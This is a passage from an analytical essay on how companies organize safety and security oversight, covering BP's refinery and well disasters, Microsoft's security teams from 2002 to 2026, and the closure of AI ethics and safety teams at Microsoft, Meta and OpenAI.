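The numbers are invented, but they show how either arrangement could help an organization. Naval Reactors tries to combine the embedded checker's knowledge with the authority to make people act on a warning. An embedded engineer can also prevent some flaws from entering the design, a benefit the table leaves out. If she halved the original number of flaws to 500, the builder and an independent checker whose mistakes were unrelated to the builder's would leave only 10.

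The same arithmetic shows how careless the builder would have to become for Sagan's objection to hold. If the checker's mistakes are unrelated to the builder's and managers heed every warning, the builder would have to miss 50% of the flaws, up from 10%, before the result was as bad as having no checker. That threshold falls to about 15% if their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, and to about 17% if their mistakes are unrelated but managers ignore half the warnings. A safety department is therefore much more likely to do harm if it shares the builders' assumptions or cannot make managers listen.

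## Decentralized safety in oil companies, 1990s to 2020s

In the late 1990s the British oil company BP left most safety decisions to its individual sites. It had divided itself into business units, such as a refinery, and each unit's leader was responsible for its profits, costs and safety. Headquarters in London wrote general policy. BP's 1997 safety policy listed 91 mandatory expectations, but business unit leaders decided how their sites carried them out.

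Large companies choose a decentralized structure partly for speed, as Monteiro, Hopkins and Frutuoso e Melo explain in *How do organizational structures impact operational safety?* Managers at headquarters become overloaded if every decision goes to them, and someone on site can respond sooner. BP also wanted to hold individual leaders accountable for results, so it gave them performance contracts with targets that affected their bonuses. The model has some appeal for safety too, because the person who spends the money is also responsible for the danger.

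BP had one refinery in North America in 1998. It had five after merging with Amoco in early 1999 and buying ARCO, another American company, in 2000. Amoco had a large central safety department. Its process safety group worked on preventing fires, explosions and major releases rather than slips and falls. The group wrote detailed standards and reported to the senior vice president in charge of the oil business.

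According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), BP dismantled this department after the merger and delegated most of its work to the business units, which saved money. Former Amoco refineries kept using the old engineering specifications, which nobody updated. A voluntary committee replaced the process safety group and mostly shared good practices informally.

### Texas City

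On March 23, 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City, a former Amoco site, restarted a unit after maintenance and overfilled a distillation tower. Flammable liquid escaped through a vent stack and formed a vapor cloud that exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. Most of them had no need to be near the unit during the startup, a dangerous time. BP had also put occupied trailers close to the unit without recognizing the risk.

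The refinery had five process safety specialists, a manager and four coordinators. They led the hazard analyses for every unit, coordinated audits and oversaw reviews of 1,500 to 2,000 changes to the plant each year, or 300 to 400 per person.

In 2004 their manager and two colleagues had already published an article on three serious incidents at BP's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland. They warned that injury statistics were a poor guide to process safety, and wrote that pressure to cut costs had discouraged Grangemouth's staff from asking the right questions, until "eventually staff stopped asking".

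However, this manager had no direct line to the refinery's leader and no line to the corporate vice president for safety, as the forensic engineer Sean Brady points out in an opinion piece for Engineers Ireland. The manager reported to the site's health, safety and environment manager, who by Brady's account knew little about process safety and had an incentive scheme that counted only personal injuries.

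BP kept auditing as a central function, so Brady slightly overstates the case in writing that the corporate safety office produced standards but played no role in ensuring that sites met them. Auditors from other BP sites examined process safety at Texas City in 2001 and 2004. But each audit lasted only a week and looked mainly at management systems, not at what people did. The auditors gave their findings to the refinery, which was responsible for correcting its own faults. In 2004 they found that 20% of the open action items were overdue. Many relief valves also lacked engineering documents, a problem the refinery had known about for roughly ten years.

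The refinery's bonus plan gave managers little reason to act quickly on safety. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that "cost leadership" determined 50% of the bonus and safety only 10%. In 2003 and 2004, the plan's only safety measure was the rate of recordable injuries, which did not include deaths. Three people died in accidents at the refinery in 2004, and managers still increased the site's bonuses.

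The Texas City refinery also tried seriously to involve everyone in safety. In 2001 its managers blamed unsafe acts for 90% of injuries, whereas Deming had attributed 94% of troubles to the system. The refinery later trained nearly all its employees to watch for unsafe behavior, and in 2004 they reported 48,000 observations. The program usually did not cover equipment, management or process safety. During the five years before the explosion, the liquid level in the distillation tower rose above the range of its gauge in more than three-quarters of startups. Operators did not report this, and managers did not look for it in the computer records.

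BP set up an outside panel on the Chemical Safety Board's recommendation to examine safety at its American refineries. James Baker, a former US secretary of state, led the panel. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) included Leveson, Admiral Bowman, formerly of Naval Reactors, and Paul Tebo, who had overseen DuPont's safety program. The panel concluded that BP had given refinery managers a great deal of discretion "without clearly defining process safety expectations, responsibilities, or accountabilities". It also found that BP's structure had produced "a number of weak process safety voices" that could not influence strategic decisions.

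### What London already knew

Reporting lines are only part of the explanation, because senior managers heard much of the bad news anyway. In 2002 a new director responsible for Texas City thought the refinery was "in complete decline" and ordered a study in consultation with London. The team counted more than 80 hydrocarbon releases in two years, warned of a possible major accident, and recommended spending another $235 million on maintenance. London executives saw the study, but BP's head of refining soon told business units to curb their spending. After the deaths in 2004, executives told Texas City to cut its capital budget for 2005 by a further 25%.

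The formal reports were much less alarming. Each refinery was supposed to send an annual safety report to the chief executive, but the reports went to the staff of the vice president for refining, who combined them and passed them up to another group of managers, who summarized them again. The summary the chief executive received for 2004 praised "real advancements" in safety and mentioned neither the three major accidents at Texas City nor the three deaths. A safety chief with direct access to him could have corrected the summary, but it is much less certain that he would then have given up the budget cuts.

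Decentralization also cannot explain all of the refinery's decline. Total maintenance spending fell by 41% between 1992 and 1999, and Amoco owned the refinery for most of that time. Amoco's process safety group reported to a senior executive but evidently did not prevent these cuts.

Headquarters ordered the largest cut after the merger. BP's chief executive wanted business units to reduce their cash costs by at least 25% in three years, and the head of refining called the target a directive. The leader of another refinery considered it unsafe and refused to carry it out in full. Texas City came close to meeting the target, partly by cutting inspection staff, training courses and fire drills. BP had centralized its cost targets but left process safety to the sites, so safety depended heavily on whether each site's leader was willing to refuse. Texas City had nine plant managers in about a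 decade, and few stayed long enough to see the results of their savings.

BP also had a procedure that could have revealed the risks of the reorganization. Before staff at Texas City changed a pump or a pipe, they had to analyze how the change might affect safety. The refinery's rules required the same for changes in staffing and organization, but managers discussed the merger, the budget cuts and the new reporting lines only informally. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that a proper review would have made the disaster less likely. In a 2002 survey that the board cites, only 44% of chemical processing companies included organizational changes in such reviews, and federal rules did not require them to.

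### The Gulf of Mexico blowout

BP appointed a new safety chief after Texas City but left its business units largely autonomous. On April 20, 2010, its Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out, killing 11 people on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig and causing an enormous oil spill.

Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who has written books about both BP accidents, argues that the structure contributed to the blowout. In his account, summarized in a paper he wrote with Monteiro and other colleagues, BP's engineers answered to the line managers whose operations they worked on. If an engineer proposed a safer method, her manager weighed it against cost and production. The manager could dismiss it too easily because no senior engineer elsewhere in the company had to assess the technical argument first. BP had also reduced its corporate staff, and the remaining experts issued guidelines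 without checking whether sites followed them.

Leveson was surprised that the people running the platforms seemed to have no safety group to consult, which fits Hopkins's account. A weak reporting line makes bad decisions more likely, but that does not prove it caused a particular one. To prove that, Hopkins would need an example of an engineer who objected to a decision at the well and would have prevailed with a more senior engineer's support. The summary of his argument gives no such example.

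### BP's safety and operational risk function

In September 2010 Bob Dudley, BP's incoming chief executive, announced a safety and operational risk function with "sweeping powers to oversee and audit the company's operations", quoted in CNNMoney's *BP shakes up management in wake of spill* (2010). Its head, Mark Bly, would report directly to Dudley. Bly already ran BP's safety and operational integrity division and had led the company's internal investigation of the blowout.

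Dittrick reported in *BP sets up safety division, restructures upstream* that the function would have its own experts in BP's operating units, including refineries and exploration projects. It was responsible for ensuring that operations followed common standards and could intervene in any of BP's technical activities. A BP spokesman said this would give Bly more power than earlier safety chiefs had, according to Claims Journal (2010). His representatives in each business unit could step in if they thought its practices did not meet BP's standards. The process safety manager at Texas City had also worked at the refinery, but he lacked this power and had no boss outside the refinery.

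BP soon gave examples of putting safety ahead of production. PropertyCasualty360 (2011) reported that BP had shut down a producing field to work on the integrity of a pipeline, and that it had turned away some drilling rigs that did not meet its standards and was negotiating modifications to others. These decisions cost money, so they are better evidence than a mission statement. But they do not show that one of Bly's specialists overruled a business leader, which the new function was supposed to make possible.

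Hopkins later said in an interview for Kerin's *Flixborough 50 Years On* that BP's new design had "led to a significant improvement in process safety", but he gave no figures. BP had also begun reviewing its bonuses and had split exploration and production into three units, so any improvement could have had several causes. Hopkins did not say whether the function had kept the powers that BP announced in 2010. He warned that companies change after a disaster that threatens their existence, but tend to return to their old ways once "memories fade and personnel move on".

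### A separate line to the chief executive

Hopkins proposes organizing engineers and process safety specialists into separate functions, each under a chief who answers to the chief executive. The specialists would still work within the business units, but more senior people in their own function would judge their performance, and they could not earn bonuses for production, profit or cost reduction. Naval Reactors similarly separates its engineers from the people who need the ship at sea.

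Many companies try to get the same result by giving a site's safety manager two bosses, the site's leader and a safety director at headquarters. Monteiro and colleagues argue that one boss usually becomes much more powerful than the other. Whoever chooses the safety manager, sets her goals and appraises her work controls her rewards, and she will want that person's approval. The other relationship, which organization charts often show as a dotted line, then gives little more than a right to exchange information. Hopkins wants the safety director to be the real boss and the dotted line to run to the site's leader.

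The argument for a separate safety reporting line is mainly that it makes warnings harder for business managers to suppress. A specialist who reports to a site manager needs that manager's cooperation to get a concern to headquarters. If she reports to a safety director, she can raise it without going through someone who would lose money by acting on it. The chief executive can still ignore the warning, as London executives largely ignored the 2002 study of Texas City.

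### Three cases at one company

Monteiro and colleagues looked for evidence of this problem at an unnamed oil and gas company. In 2016 and 2017 they observed meetings, interviewed staff and read technical and administrative documents in its exploration and production business. The head of safety was two levels below the chief executive. The operating units' safety managers answered to the units' general managers and had only a secondary reporting line to the corporate safety department. By contrast, when the company reorganized human resources at about the same time, it made the units' personnel managers answer to headquarters.

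In one case, two production plants each had a spare pump out of service in a system that supplied fluid for protection. The first plant still had the one pump it needed, but its staff treated the loss of the spare as a change, analyzed the risk and acquired an expensive temporary backup. Staff at the second plant, which still had the two pumps it needed, decided that nothing had changed because the system could still meet demand. They ran the plant for almost two months without extra protection. Regulators discovered the difference and shut the second plant down until it repaired the pump or assessed the risk.

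The researchers did not calculate which plant was in more danger, but the calculation is short. Let *f* be the probability that a pump fails when needed, and assume that failures are independent. Without its spare, the first plant loses its protection with probability *f*. The second loses it if either remaining pump fails, which has a probability of 1 − (1 − *f*)², or nearly 2*f*. With all pumps available, the probabilities are *f*² for the first plant and 3*f*² − 2*f*³ for the second. If *f* is 5%, the results are:

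| Plant | Risk of losing protection, all pumps available | Risk without the spare |
|---|---|---|
| First: needs one of two pumps | 0.25% | 5% |
| Second: needs two of three pumps | 0.73% | 9.75% |

The second plant's risk had therefore risen about thirteenfold, to nearly twice what the first plant's would have been without the temporary backup. A specialist would probably have spotted this quickly, but the staff were recording on a form whether there had been a "change".

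In another case, the company's engineering department required gas to be separated and burned off in a flare during a certain kind of work on oil wells. One production unit did not have enough flares, so it carried out a simple hazard analysis and approved its own waiver, which allowed the gas to escape into the air while workers monitored it with portable detectors. The unit approved three such waivers in two months. On one job nobody monitored the gas, and about two hours after work began, the gas caught fire and severely injured two operators.

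Nobody had consulted the engineers who wrote the standard. This is the clearest support for giving control of the requirements to people who are not responsible for production, as NASA did after Columbia. An independent engineer might also have approved the waiver, but the shortage of flares would not have been her own problem.

The company's senior managers dealt with a third problem much better. They asked a corporate safety expert to look for bad practices in offshore maintenance, and he found that units were loosening bolts on pressurized pipes under a procedure that left out important requirements of an industry standard. The managers stopped the practice immediately, although this was expensive and disrupted maintenance schedules. Monteiro and colleagues sensibly conclude that a company should not depend on having such managers, but the case also shows that an expert with only advisory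 powers can be effective if his superiors want to hear about problems.

The faulty procedure had come from a central maintenance department, and the units had followed it. Decentralization carries a different risk, because each site can make its own mistakes. Suppose a company has 20 units, and each has a 2% chance per year of making a serious error that a central specialist would catch. The probability that at least one unit makes such an error in a given year is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. A central specialist would be valuable there, but a mistake in her instructions could affect all 20 units at once.

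The company's central process safety experts were split between two departments, and when one department gave unwelcome advice, people from the units sometimes asked the other. The experts had to meet informally to keep their answers consistent. One department had only one person doing technical work on process safety, with what the researchers call "an impossible workload".

The research illustrates Hopkins's theory in useful detail but is a weak test of it. Hopkins was one of the three researchers, who chose a highly decentralized company in order to collect examples of the harm decentralization does. They did not study a centralized company, which might have had just as many accidents for other reasons. The two plants with the missing pumps had the same reporting structure, yet one of them handled the problem well.

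### Thirty professionals at nine companies

Savitha Balu examined the theory more independently in her 2019 thesis at the Australian National University, *The Organisational Salience and the Perceived Influence of Operational Safety Professionals*. She gathered the views and experiences of 30 professionals from nine companies in Australia's resources sector. Her case study of each company compared the formal position of its safety specialists with how much influence they thought they had on decisions.

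The specialists typically could not fulfill their responsibilities within their assigned roles, and got things done by challenging or working around the formal structure. Balu concluded that structure affected whether important technical details reached decision-makers, which supports Hopkins. But she found that leaders' support, management systems and the specialists' own credibility could also strengthen or weaken their influence.

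Personal credibility is an unreliable substitute for authority. Many people in the companies expected safety specialists to be persuasive, which Balu took as a sign that they did not expect specialists to have much formal power. A respected engineer may win an argument that a newcomer would lose with the same evidence, and the company loses that advantage when she retires. But Balu's findings also mean that a new reporting line may achieve little if the chief executive is not interested in what specialists report through it. The chief executive can also change the structure, so a specialist's independence partly depends on his continued support.

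With about three people from each company, Balu could not separate the effects of these factors statistically. She also relied on the specialists' perceptions. Specialists who felt ignored may have had more influence than they realized, or they may have lost arguments they deserved to lose. Her study is good evidence that Hopkins identified a common difficulty, but it does not show how many accidents his design would prevent.

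### Longford

An accident at Esso's gas plant in Longford, Victoria, Australia, shows why Hopkins wants specialists to stay in the business units. In 1992 Esso moved the plant's engineers to its head office in Melbourne, about 200 kilometers away. Operators and supervisors continued to run the plant and could ask the engineers for help.

On September 25, 1998, warm oil stopped flowing through the plant, and a heat exchanger became so cold that its steel turned brittle. The people on site did not understand the danger and restarted the flow. The heat exchanger broke and released gas, which caught fire. The accident killed two workers, injured eight and left most of Victoria without gas for about two weeks.

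The royal commission that investigated the accident concluded that moving the engineers had deprived operators of the knowledge they gained from daily contact with them. Operators could ask the engineers in Melbourne about cold steel, but they had to recognize the danger first. An engineer at the plant might have noticed the ice on the equipment herself. The engineers also lost chances to learn about smaller upsets that could have warned them of a larger one.

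The move was only one cause of the accident. Esso had planned a hazard study of that part of the plant but never carried it out, and had not trained operators to deal with a loss of warm oil. Engineers on site might also have missed the danger. The accident is still a warning to any company that responds to Texas City by moving its specialists to headquarters. They would be more independent of the site's manager there, but would see much less of what they were supposed to check.

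Hopkins's design avoids this trade-off by having specialists work at each hazardous site but report to managers outside it, which requires enough qualified people to cover every site. BP had five process safety staff at Texas City but gave them too little authority. The company that Monteiro and colleagues studied had one overworked expert, who would not have had time to find out which operations to stop even if he had been given the power to stop them.

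## Security teams at Microsoft, 2002 to 2026

The case for integration is strongest in software security, because programmers create small flaws all the time and can remove many of them as they work. Microsoft is a useful example because it has organized its security staff in several different ways since 2002.

In January 2002 Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, told all its employees in an email that when they had to choose between adding features and fixing security problems, "we need to choose security." Fast-spreading worms such as Code Red and Nimda had recently embarrassed the company (eWeek, *How Reorganization Might Change Microsoft's Security Strategy*). According to TechSpective's *The business world owes a lot to Microsoft Trustworthy Computing* (2014), a small security team responded by halting work on Windows Server 2003, training nearly 10,000 developers and going back through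 the code.

### The Security Development Lifecycle

Microsoft turned this emergency effort into a standard process, the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL). In Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL*, Steve Lipner, who helped design it, dates its launch to July 2004. *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) describes the process, which Microsoft was making mandatory for almost any software that handled personal data, connected to a network or ran in an organization. The exceptions included games for very young children.

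Engineers had to take security training every year. When a product team began planning a release, a central security team assigned it an adviser, called a "security buddy", who stayed with the project until the release.

During design, the product team did threat modeling. For each component, the engineers listed what an attacker might want, how the attacker could reach it and how likely the attacker was to do harm, then chose countermeasures. For a mail server, they might list the stored messages as a target and the login page as a way in, and decide to limit password attempts.

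While writing the code, the team scanned it for common mistakes with specialized tools and "fuzzed" it, feeding it malformed input to see whether it failed. Developers also reviewed each other's code. Once the software was functionally complete, the team reviewed and tested the code again.

The central team carried out a Final Security Review two to six months before the software was finished. It questioned the product team and, for major products, tried to break into the software. It also re-examined bugs that the product team had flagged as security problems and then dismissed. NASA's safety panel had wanted a similar check on how the Shuttle contractor classified problems.

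Lipner and Howard write that the review gave the product team and top management an independent opinion on whether the software was ready, and was not simply a pass/fail exercise. They do not say that the reviewers could block a release. The opinion evidently had some influence, because the first such review significantly affected the default settings of Windows Server 2003.

Microsoft kept the central team small so that product teams would remain responsible for security and solve their own problems. If the final attempt to break in found many flaws, the product team was expected to revisit the earlier steps and not just fix those flaws, an approach Deming would have approved of. The central team still owned the process, trained the engineers, supplied the advisers and did the final review. Lipner and Howard call such a group "critical" to the SDL's success. Microsoft's best-known example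 of integration therefore does not support the strong claim.

### Before and after the SDL

Windows Server 2003 was the first Microsoft operating system to go through large parts of the process. In an interview published by Microsoft, Michael Howard said it had 63% fewer critical or important vulnerabilities in its first year than Windows 2000 did in its first year. eWeek reported a similar gap in security bulletins, the notices Microsoft issues with its fixes, with 62 for Windows 2000 and 24 for Windows Server 2003. Windows 2000 came out three years earlier, so the bulletin totals are comparable only if they cover equal periods. If they do, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

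Other products also improved. Microsoft issued only one security bulletin for the web server built into Windows Server 2003 in the two years after its release, and the flaw was in a component that customers had to choose to install.

The counts cannot show how much of the improvement came from integration, because Microsoft introduced training, threat modeling, new tools, safer default settings and a central review at about the same time. If the central review prevented most of the flaws, the counts would support a dedicated team at least as strongly as they support integration. The central team's members thought threat modeling mattered most, but Lipner and Howard describe this as opinion based on anecdotal evidence.

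The figures also cover only flaws that somebody found and Microsoft acknowledged. Outside researchers may have searched one product harder than the other. If they paid more attention to Windows after the worms, the true improvement was larger than the measured one, but a product with fewer users might have attracted fewer searches. Microsoft also had to rate the severity of the Windows 2000 bulletins retroactively, because it had no formal rating system when that product came out. Lipner and Howard called the results encouraging but said it was too early for conclusive claims.

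### The end of a separate group in 2014

By 2014 the Security Development Lifecycle belonged to the Trustworthy Computing group, led by Scott Charney. That September Microsoft closed the group as a separate unit during a round of 2,100 layoffs. According to MacSurfer's *Microsoft reorgs its Trustworthy Computing group; cuts some staff*, the company cut an undisclosed number of the group's employees. Microsoft moved the engineers to its Cloud and Enterprise division and the policy staff to its legal department.

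Charney explained the decision in Microsoft's *Looking Forward Trustworthy Computing* (2014). He argued that Microsoft had designed its security processes for boxed products that shipped every three years, whereas engineers now updated cloud services continually. He wrote that every group at Microsoft had embraced security, and that moving his staff into engineering would speed up decisions and increase accountability. He said that he had designed the changes himself and that they did not mean the company cared less about security.

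His point about speed is good. A review that begins two to six months before completion cannot work for a service that changes every week, so more of the checking has to happen automatically or within the team. But Microsoft could have redesigned the reviews without changing whom the reviewers reported to. Charney's team was now part of one of the divisions whose work it was supposed to check, which made it more dependent on that division's managers.

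Charney wrote that "a level of centralized tools and oversight" was still needed, and his team kept company-wide responsibility for the SDL. Microsoft changed where the staff sat and whom they reported to, but the same people still owned the requirements. The layoffs make the results harder to judge, since any later weakness could have come from having fewer staff rather than from where they worked.

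### The 2023 email intrusion

In May and June 2023, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government broke into the Microsoft email accounts of 22 organizations and more than 500 people. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the American ambassador to China. The hackers took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The US Department of Homeland Security asked the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and industry experts, to investigate, and the board published its findings in *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

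The hackers had a stolen signing key, a secret code that Microsoft used to create login tokens. Mail servers accept these tokens as proof of identity, so anyone with the key could forge tokens to get into other people's mailboxes. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021. It replaced the keys for consumer accounts by hand, but stopped replacing them altogether after the process contributed to a major outage in 2021. It had no automatic alert for keys that were too old.

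The stolen key should have worked only for consumer accounts. But Microsoft had combined the lists of valid keys for consumer and business accounts without properly updating the software that distinguished them, so business email also accepted the forged tokens. The State Department discovered the intrusion through an alert it had built itself, using logs that Microsoft provided only to customers with a premium license.

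The Cyber Safety Review Board called Microsoft's security culture "inadequate" and said the intrusion "should never have occurred". Other cloud companies had protections that Microsoft lacked. Google, for example, had automated key replacement wherever possible and recorded most of the credentials it issued so that it could recognize forgeries. The Board was also troubled that Microsoft took six months to correct its public explanation of the theft after learning that the explanation had no evidence behind it. By the end of the review, Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key.

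The Board concluded that Microsoft had "drifted away" from the priorities in Gates's 2002 email. It wanted the chief executive and the board of directors to oversee security directly, hold senior managers accountable and consider delaying new features until security had improved. It did not recommend bringing back a separate group, and it did not mention the 2014 reorganization in its findings on Microsoft's culture.

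The evidence does not show that keeping Trustworthy Computing separate in 2014 would have prevented the intrusion. Microsoft had designed the consumer login system more than 20 years before the Board's report and had always replaced its keys by hand. Trustworthy Computing existed for 12 of those years without changing this. An independent security group might still have challenged Microsoft's choice of reliability over security when it stopped replacing the keys.

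### Deputy security chiefs

Microsoft started a security program, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023 and expanded it in May 2024, a month after the Board published its findings. Microsoft's *Security above all else* (2024) announced deputy chief information security officers who would work with engineering teams under a central security chief. Senior executives would review progress every week, and the board of directors would review it every quarter. Part of the top executives' pay would depend on meeting security goals, which included replacing signing keys automatically.

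The central security chief, Igor Tsyganskiy, began with 13 deputies, according to IT Brew's *Microsoft focused on cybersecurity brings in 13 new deputy CISOs* (2024). SecurityWeek's *CISO Conversations* later put the number at 14, each reporting to Tsyganskiy and, where relevant, to the head of a product. Hopkins warned about this kind of two-boss arrangement. Mark Russinovich, the deputy for the Azure cloud service, told SecurityWeek that no single person could be an expert in everything Microsoft makes.

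Some deputies also had engineering jobs in the areas they were supposed to check. Russinovich was Azure's chief technology officer, and Igor Sakhnov led engineering for Microsoft's identity systems while serving as the deputy for identity, Microsoft said in a series of interviews. They had the knowledge and authority to fix problems, but they might have to assess the risks of their own decisions, as the official with four roles at Johnson did.

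The central chief then became less independent. In June 2025 Microsoft moved Tsyganskiy from its security division to the division run by Scott Guthrie, according to CyberExperts' *Microsoft Shakes Up Cybersecurity Leadership Amid Strategic Shift*, which cites Business Insider. Guthrie was responsible for Azure and was Russinovich's product boss. If Russinovich wanted to delay an Azure release for security reasons, both of his reporting lines would now lead to the executive who wanted the release. The weekly executive reviews and quarterly board reviews could provide another route, but only if someone raised the disagreement there.

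In February 2026, Nadella's message to employees, *Updates in two of our core priorities*, announced that Hayete Gallot was taking over the security division from Charlie Bell and would report directly to the chief executive. According to TMTPost's *微软安全部门裁员数百人*, by July she had replaced at least eight executives who had reported to Bell, and the division had cut several hundred jobs. PYMNTS's *Microsoft’s New Security Chief Replaces Top Execs to Force an AI Overhaul* (2026) describes a shift toward AI security products. These changes concern a business that sells security products, so they do not show that Microsoft cut the staff who protect its own systems.

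### Results up to 2026

Microsoft divided the initiative into 28 objectives and has regularly reported its progress. The April 2025 figures in the table come from Cyber Security News' *Microsoft’s Secure Future Initiative*, and the later ones from Microsoft's *November 2025 SFI Progress Report* (2025) and *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026).

| Status of objectives | April 2025 | November 2025 | July 2026 |
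|---|---|---|---|
| Reached target | None reported | None reported | 3 |
| Nearing completion | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Significant progress | 11 | 12 | 12 |

If there were still 28 objectives in July 2026, Microsoft had not yet made what it considered significant progress on ten of them. Some results are impressive. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) reports that 99.97% of user and device pairs had phishing-resistant login protection. The company had also removed 1.4 million unused applications that could have given attackers a way in. Microsoft described security as "a core responsibility for every employee" but also credited the deputies and a central register of risks.

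These figures measure precautions, not whether attackers succeed less often. Microsoft chose the objectives and assessed its own progress. Part of its executives' pay depends on the program, which gives them a reason to take it seriously but also to prefer easy goals. *Accountability, oversight and AI* (Geller, 2026) likewise reports that the company's leaders say they are seeing results. An outside check would provide better evidence. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that the US government's cybersecurity agency verify the major cloud companies' security practices every year and publish its findings.

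### Which flaws integration suits

Integration works well for ordinary coding mistakes because developers can learn from them quickly. If a team creates 200 security flaws a year and new training and tools reduce the number to 140, the team can tell within a year that the changes probably helped, because chance would rarely produce such a large drop. But if a company expects a catastrophic failure once every 20 years and wants to halve that risk, it would need about 120 years without a failure to be 95% confident that the risk was that low.

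Flaws are also cheaper to fix early. If a flaw costs $500 to fix while a developer is writing the code and $10,000 after release, catching 150 of a year's 200 flaws early saves more than $1.4 million. A central team would struggle to read every line of code in time, but an automated tool can warn each developer within minutes.

If a development team is too optimistic about its code, outside researchers and customers will also often report the flaws it missed, and the company can count them. A Shuttle manager who was too optimistic about foam might have received no such correction before an accident.

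These advantages shrink when a single mistake can do great harm before anyone notices it. Microsoft could cancel the stolen signing key but could not recover the emails. Deming's inspection rule would support checking such a key every time, even if problems were rare. A scanning tool would not have flagged the decision to stop replacing keys, because it was not a coding mistake. Challenging it required someone who understood the whole login system and had enough authority to insist on a safe alternative.

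AI may make some of these larger weaknesses easier to find. Microsoft has built a system of AI agents that examines a cloud service's code, login settings and network together to find dangerous combinations that a review of one part would miss. Microsoft's security engineers confirmed more than 90% of the system's findings, so it raises few false alarms, but the figure does not measure how many weaknesses it overlooks.

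## AI companies close safety and ethics teams, 2022 to 2024

In October 2022 Microsoft moved most of its Ethics and Society team to other parts of the company. The team helped people who designed AI products think about the harm those products might do. The team had about 30 members at its peak in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers, and about seven after the reorganization, according to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*. On March 6, 2023, Microsoft told the remaining members that it was eliminating the team as part of layoffs of 10,000 employees. Meta and OpenAI broke up three more teams by the end of October 2024.

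### Microsoft's Ethics and Society team

John Montgomery, a corporate vice president for AI at Microsoft, explained the October cuts in a meeting, and Platformer obtained a recording. He said top executives were putting "very very high" pressure on managers to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. When an employee asked him to reconsider, he refused because "the pressures remain the same". He denied that the team was going away and said it was "evolving toward putting more of the energy within the individual product teams".

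Montgomery said he was moving people because his superiors were in a hurry. He described integration as the result of the change, not the reason for it. A manager who mainly wanted product teams to take over a central team's work would probably give them time to learn it.

Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's rules for AI, but dispersed many of the people who helped engineers follow them. A former member of the Ethics and Society team said that colleagues often read the office's principles and did not know how to apply them. The team showed them how, roughly as the "security buddies" did for security. It also invented a role-playing game called Judgment Call to help designers imagine what could go wrong.

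Microsoft replied that over six years it had increased the number of people in its product teams and the Office of Responsible AI who, "along with all of us at Microsoft", were accountable for putting its principles into practice. This defense is reasonable, but a six-year increase does not show whether the number rose or fell after October 2022. One employee said the closure had "exposed the business to risk and human beings to risk".

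A dispute over Bing Image Creator, which generates images from text, gives a better idea of how much power the team had. In 2022 its researchers found that prompts containing just an artist's name and a medium produced images almost impossible to tell from the artist's own work. They suggested blocking the names of living artists and creating a marketplace for their work. Employees say Microsoft did neither before it launched the tool in a few countries. Microsoft says it modified the tool to address the team's concerns. Both accounts may be true, since Microsoft could have made other changes. In their memo, the researchers warned mainly of damage to Microsoft's brand, as one might expect given that they could persuade product managers but not overrule them.

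### Meta's Responsible AI team

In September 2022 Meta closed its Responsible Innovation team, which considered the possible downsides of the company's products. A vice president had been promoting the team a year earlier, according to *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products* (Taylor, 2022).

Meta also had a Responsible AI team, which worked on privacy, fairness, accountability and transparency. In a statement for the British government's AI Safety Summit in early November 2023, Meta wrote that "we continue to invest in our Responsible AI Team". Later that month it split the team up. Most members moved to the generative AI group and some to the AI infrastructure unit, according to Verdict's *Meta disbands Responsible AI team to focus more on generative AI* (2023). Meta wanted to put more resources into generative AI, and the former members were to keep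 supporting work on responsible AI across the company.

Advocates of integration could approve of this because it moved staff closer to the people building the models. But continuing to support an effort is a weaker commitment than being assigned to it. If a fairness researcher's new manager needs help with a chatbot launch, her earlier work may stop without anyone deciding to end it.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

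OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to find ways to control future AI systems that might be smarter than all humans combined. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist and a cofounder, and the researcher Jan Leike led it. That December the team published experiments in which a less powerful AI model controlled a more powerful one. People would face a similar problem supervising a system more intelligent than they are.

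Both of the team's leaders left in May 2024. OpenAI then told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them within the company, according to *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024). Goldman (2024), citing Bloomberg, noted that their work would become part of OpenAI's broader research.

Leike wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, thanked him and said the company needed a "very tight feedback loop", rigorous testing and "harmony of safety and capabilities". Kahn read their reply as a shift from theoretical work on future models toward testing models under development.

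Close contact with developers helps researchers test existing models. It helps less with a problem that may not appear for several years, because no current product depends on solving it. If 25 researchers join other teams and each spends a fifth of their time on the old problem, the company has the equivalent of five full-time researchers working on it, and the 25 no longer share a manager or a plan.

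### The promised computing power

OpenAI had promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is the processing power AI researchers need to run experiments. About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20%. Its compute came from OpenAI's regular budget, which the company reassessed every quarter, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for more.

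One of these people said that OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the 20%. The promise could have meant any of the following shares of the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023:

| Interpretation | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% each year | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 20% in total, spread evenly | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 20% in total, mostly at the end | 1% | 1% | 1% | 17% |

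The team lasted ten months, so under the last interpretation OpenAI could have given it almost nothing without breaking the promise. The promise also covered only capacity "secured to date", so if OpenAI's capacity later grew tenfold, 20% of the 2023 amount would be only 2% of the new total.

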